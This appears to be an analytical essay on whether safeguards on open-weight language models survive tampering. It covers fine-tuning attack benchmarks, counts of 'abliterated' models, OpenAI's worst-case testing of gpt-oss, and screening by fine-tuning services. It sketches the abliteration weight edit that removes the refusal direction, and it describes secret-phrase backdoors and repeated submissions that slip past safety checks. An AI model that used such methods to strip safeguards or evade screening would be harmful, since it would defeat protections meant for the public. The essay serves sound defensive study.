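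Averaging over the attack can also hide a late drop in safety. Suppose two models are attacked for 500 steps and their ability stays the same throughout. One has a safety of 0.66 the whole time, while the other stays at 0.75 for 400 steps and then drops to 0.30. Both get the same score, but an attacker who trains for all 500 steps gets far more hazardous knowledge from the second. The integral is more informative about attackers who stop early.

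TAR thus has the best worst-case result among the protected models in TamperBench but the lowest score in TamperTest. The results are compatible, because both teams found that TAR resists attacks to some degree and loses much of its ability. They disagree only about how much that loss should count against a defence. A ranking of defences is of little use unless readers know how it weighs lost ability, and publishing safety and ability scores separately would let them choose their own weighting.

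### The case for raising the cost

Defenders can reply that these tests set too high a standard, because a safeguard can be worth having even if some attackers can remove it. Casper and colleagues aim only to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, and Qi and colleagues accept that a defence that makes attacks harder on average could be valuable even if it does nothing in the worst case. If a defence fails under only a few settings, an attacker has to find them, and some people will lack the skill or patience.

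This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how much the cost rises. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $20 a run, trying all 40 of TamperBench's settings for one attack would cost $800. That might deter someone who is merely curious, but hardly anyone with a serious plan to cause harm.

The comparison with safes also favours the defender too much. Fifteen minutes of resistance is valuable in a bank because an alarm may bring the police before the burglar finishes. Nobody interrupts someone fine-tuning a downloaded model, so a delay is useful only if it uses up something the attacker can't easily get more of.

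Good training data might be such a resource, as O'Brien and colleagues expect, and so might expertise. To test whether a defence raises attackers' costs, researchers could give people with different levels of skill a protected model and a budget, then record how many restored the harmful behaviour and how much they spent. The comparisons described here instead use attacks designed by specialists, and count steps or measure the resulting harm.

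## What happens to open-weight models after release

Making safeguards expensive to remove protects a model only if every attacker has to pay to remove them. Once the weights are public, one person can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which everyone else can download for free. If the removal costs $800 and a thousand people use the modified model, the cost is 80 cents per user.

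Many people publish models with the safeguards removed, using labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

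### What the counts include

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The company searched Hugging Face by keyword, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 copies in compressed formats, which run on ordinary computers. Merged models and datasets brought the total to 12,360.

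That is nearly twice the July figure, even though it is from four months earlier, so the total depends heavily on the definition. 10a Labs also did not have anyone check GPT-5's sorting. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found about 2.67 million public model repositories on the site at the end of February, so by either count these models are less than 0.5% of them.

Modified models are hard to withdraw because deleting an original does not delete its copies in other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so acting against a few accounts would have more effect than acting against the many people who make the originals. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies of its models remain elsewhere.

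Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for cyberattacks, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that. In early October 2026, the site took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same maker still on the site in November.

### What the counts leave out

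None of these figures measures how many people use the models, because a downloaded model runs on the user's own machine and its developer can't see the requests. Download counts are only a rough substitute. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of users, while automated software tests may download a small model repeatedly. But the report finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other available usage data, so they are probably better for comparing models than for estimating how many people use one.

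Public software gives some indication of what people use modified models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a modified model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious category is broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine of the 1,643 applications were dedicated malware generators, and 37% were general chatbots.

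Most of these applications seem to have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and these applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each. The 109 applications built on one producer's models had 4,264 of those stars, so the others averaged fewer than five each. Criminals may keep their own tools private.

The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended that someone planning scam calls use a tool for removing safeguards. It also quotes experts who see legitimate uses for uncensored AI, such as security research and simulating possible terrorist attacks for the police. These reports are not enough to estimate how common misuse is or how much the missing safeguards contributed to it.

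The counts also leave out models that lost their safeguards by accident. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models made by supervised fine-tuning account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face. Some of these models have probably become less safe, since fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, but few of their makers would think to label them "uncensored". Invariance training is mainly meant for these models, and nobody seems to have counted how many of them are affected.

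### Removal without training

People who deliberately remove safeguards now often do so without fine-tuning. In the first months of 2026, 54% of the new originals came from Heretic, a free tool that automates "abliteration", which builds on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses.

Abliteration compares the model's internal activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers, and finds a direction r in which they differ. It then edits weight matrices so that they no longer produce any output in that direction:

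W′ = W − r rᵀ W, where r has length 1.

For any input x, the component of W′x along r is rᵀWx − rᵀWx = 0. Abliteration involves no training steps, so a guarantee that covers every fine-tuning run of up to 500 steps doesn't cover it. However, it adds no knowledge, so the model still lacks the knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data.

Heretic also made safeguards much easier to remove. People published about 89 original modified models a month before its release in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the months after. 10a Labs notes that the number of applications had started to rise faster several months earlier, when ready-to-run copies became easier to get. For most users, the skill needed to remove a safeguard therefore probably mattered less than how easily they could install an already modified model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that modified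 models comply with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it assumed that people would remove the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

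The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% and preserved its general abilities. To increase its biological capability, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including questions about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

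Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a model that OpenAI offered only through its own service and had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison also included three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the results.

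| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

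On the long answers, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to respond. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the released model would therefore have been very misleading.

Training hardly improved performance in cybersecurity. The gain on the hardest competition challenges was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

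Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological capability of open-weight models. They did not fine-tune the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either field.

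This approach replaces a promise that safeguards will last with an estimate of what happens without them. Let H be a measure of harmful capability, and h the highest level the developer will accept. The developer now needs to show that

the maximum of H(A(M)) over all A in C is below h,

where M is the released model and C is again the set of adaptations within the attacker's means. The condition can hold even if every safeguard fails.

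It is hard to establish how capable an open-weight model could become after release, because no one can try every adaptation. The best result testers achieve is only a lower bound, since someone else may do better. Wallace and colleagues name several ways to do so, such as using more specialist data, giving the model better tools, or training it further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their estimate of the maximum relies on the strength of their own attempt, which used OpenAI's best training methods.

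METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR was satisfied on five of its six most urgent points, but OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore repeat some of the tests but can't check the value of h. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could only propose changes that would take OpenAI no more than 14 working days, and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

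Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in comparing a new model with existing ones. If each of ten releases scores three points above the best open-weight model before it, the individual increases are small but total 30 points. The researchers therefore recommend considering absolute risk too, and they expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the "High" level. A developer could then no longer justify a release by showing that the model is harmless without safeguards.

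### Newer and more capable models

By 2026, developers of open-weight models were treating hacking ability as a reason for caution. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the weights to allow for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had improved the model's performance on coding and long, multi-step tasks solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

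This matters for worst-case testing because GLM-5.2 was an open-weight model, so in principle anyone with enough skill, data and money could have made similar improvements. OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability may therefore not hold for other models. Z.ai may have spent far more than the attacker in OpenAI's study could afford, in which case OpenAI's estimate depends heavily on the assumed budget.

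Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's account of how it measured and deliberately lowered the model's ability to write working exploits. As with unlearning, a low score before release can't show whether the ability is gone or only suppressed.

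Even a permanent reduction in hacking ability would have a limited effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights are already public. An attacker can start from K3, so the reduction can withhold at most the hacking ability that the new model would have added. By 11 November, a week after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, someone was advertising an "unrestricted" version of K3.1 on Hugging Face. That label doesn't show whether the hacking ability had returned.

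The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the older model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in this field as of June 2026, scored 24%. On 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, whereas the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations during the evaluation. Making a model's safeguards resistant to fine-tuning would achieve little if they don't prevent such attempts at release.

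Developers also want customers to fine-tune their models. Amazon (2026) says one reason it published the weights of its Ergo model was to let customers customise it with their own data. A defence that blocks all further training, as SpecDef does, would prevent this.

### Fine-tuning through a company's own service

A company that keeps the weights and fine-tunes the model for its customers has much more control. It can screen the data, add safety examples during training, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. If the model fails, the company can repair it or refuse to run it. After deployment, the company can monitor requests and, as Cisco points out, revoke a customer's access.

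Screening alone is not enough, because harmless data can weaken refusals too. The test after training matters more, because the company then only has to show that the one model training has just produced has a high enough safety score. It can measure that score without predicting the effect of the data, the learning rate or the random seed. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model needs S(A(M)) > s for every adaptation in C, including those that nobody has thought of.

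Suppose the company gives each fine-tuned model 300 randomly chosen harmful requests and approves it only if it refuses them all. For a single model that passes, the company can be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than 1% of such requests. This holds for any method of fine-tuning, but the company can't get comparable assurance about weights that people have downloaded.

The guarantee is weaker if a customer can keep submitting models. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of passing the test. If a customer submits 20 such models and each is tested on a fresh set of requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The company can limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure.

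A customer could also train a model to behave well unless a request contains a secret phrase. Random test requests would almost certainly not include the phrase, so the model would pass. Monitoring the model's answers during use could catch some of this behaviour, and the company could then withdraw the model.

All these guarantees end if the customer can download the fine-tuned weights. For an open-weight model, a fine-tuning service can protect honest customers from accidental damage, but an attacker can bypass it by downloading the original weights. The company running the service also has to want the safeguards. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Gizmodo reports that a startup called Abliteration has launched a model based on GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards.
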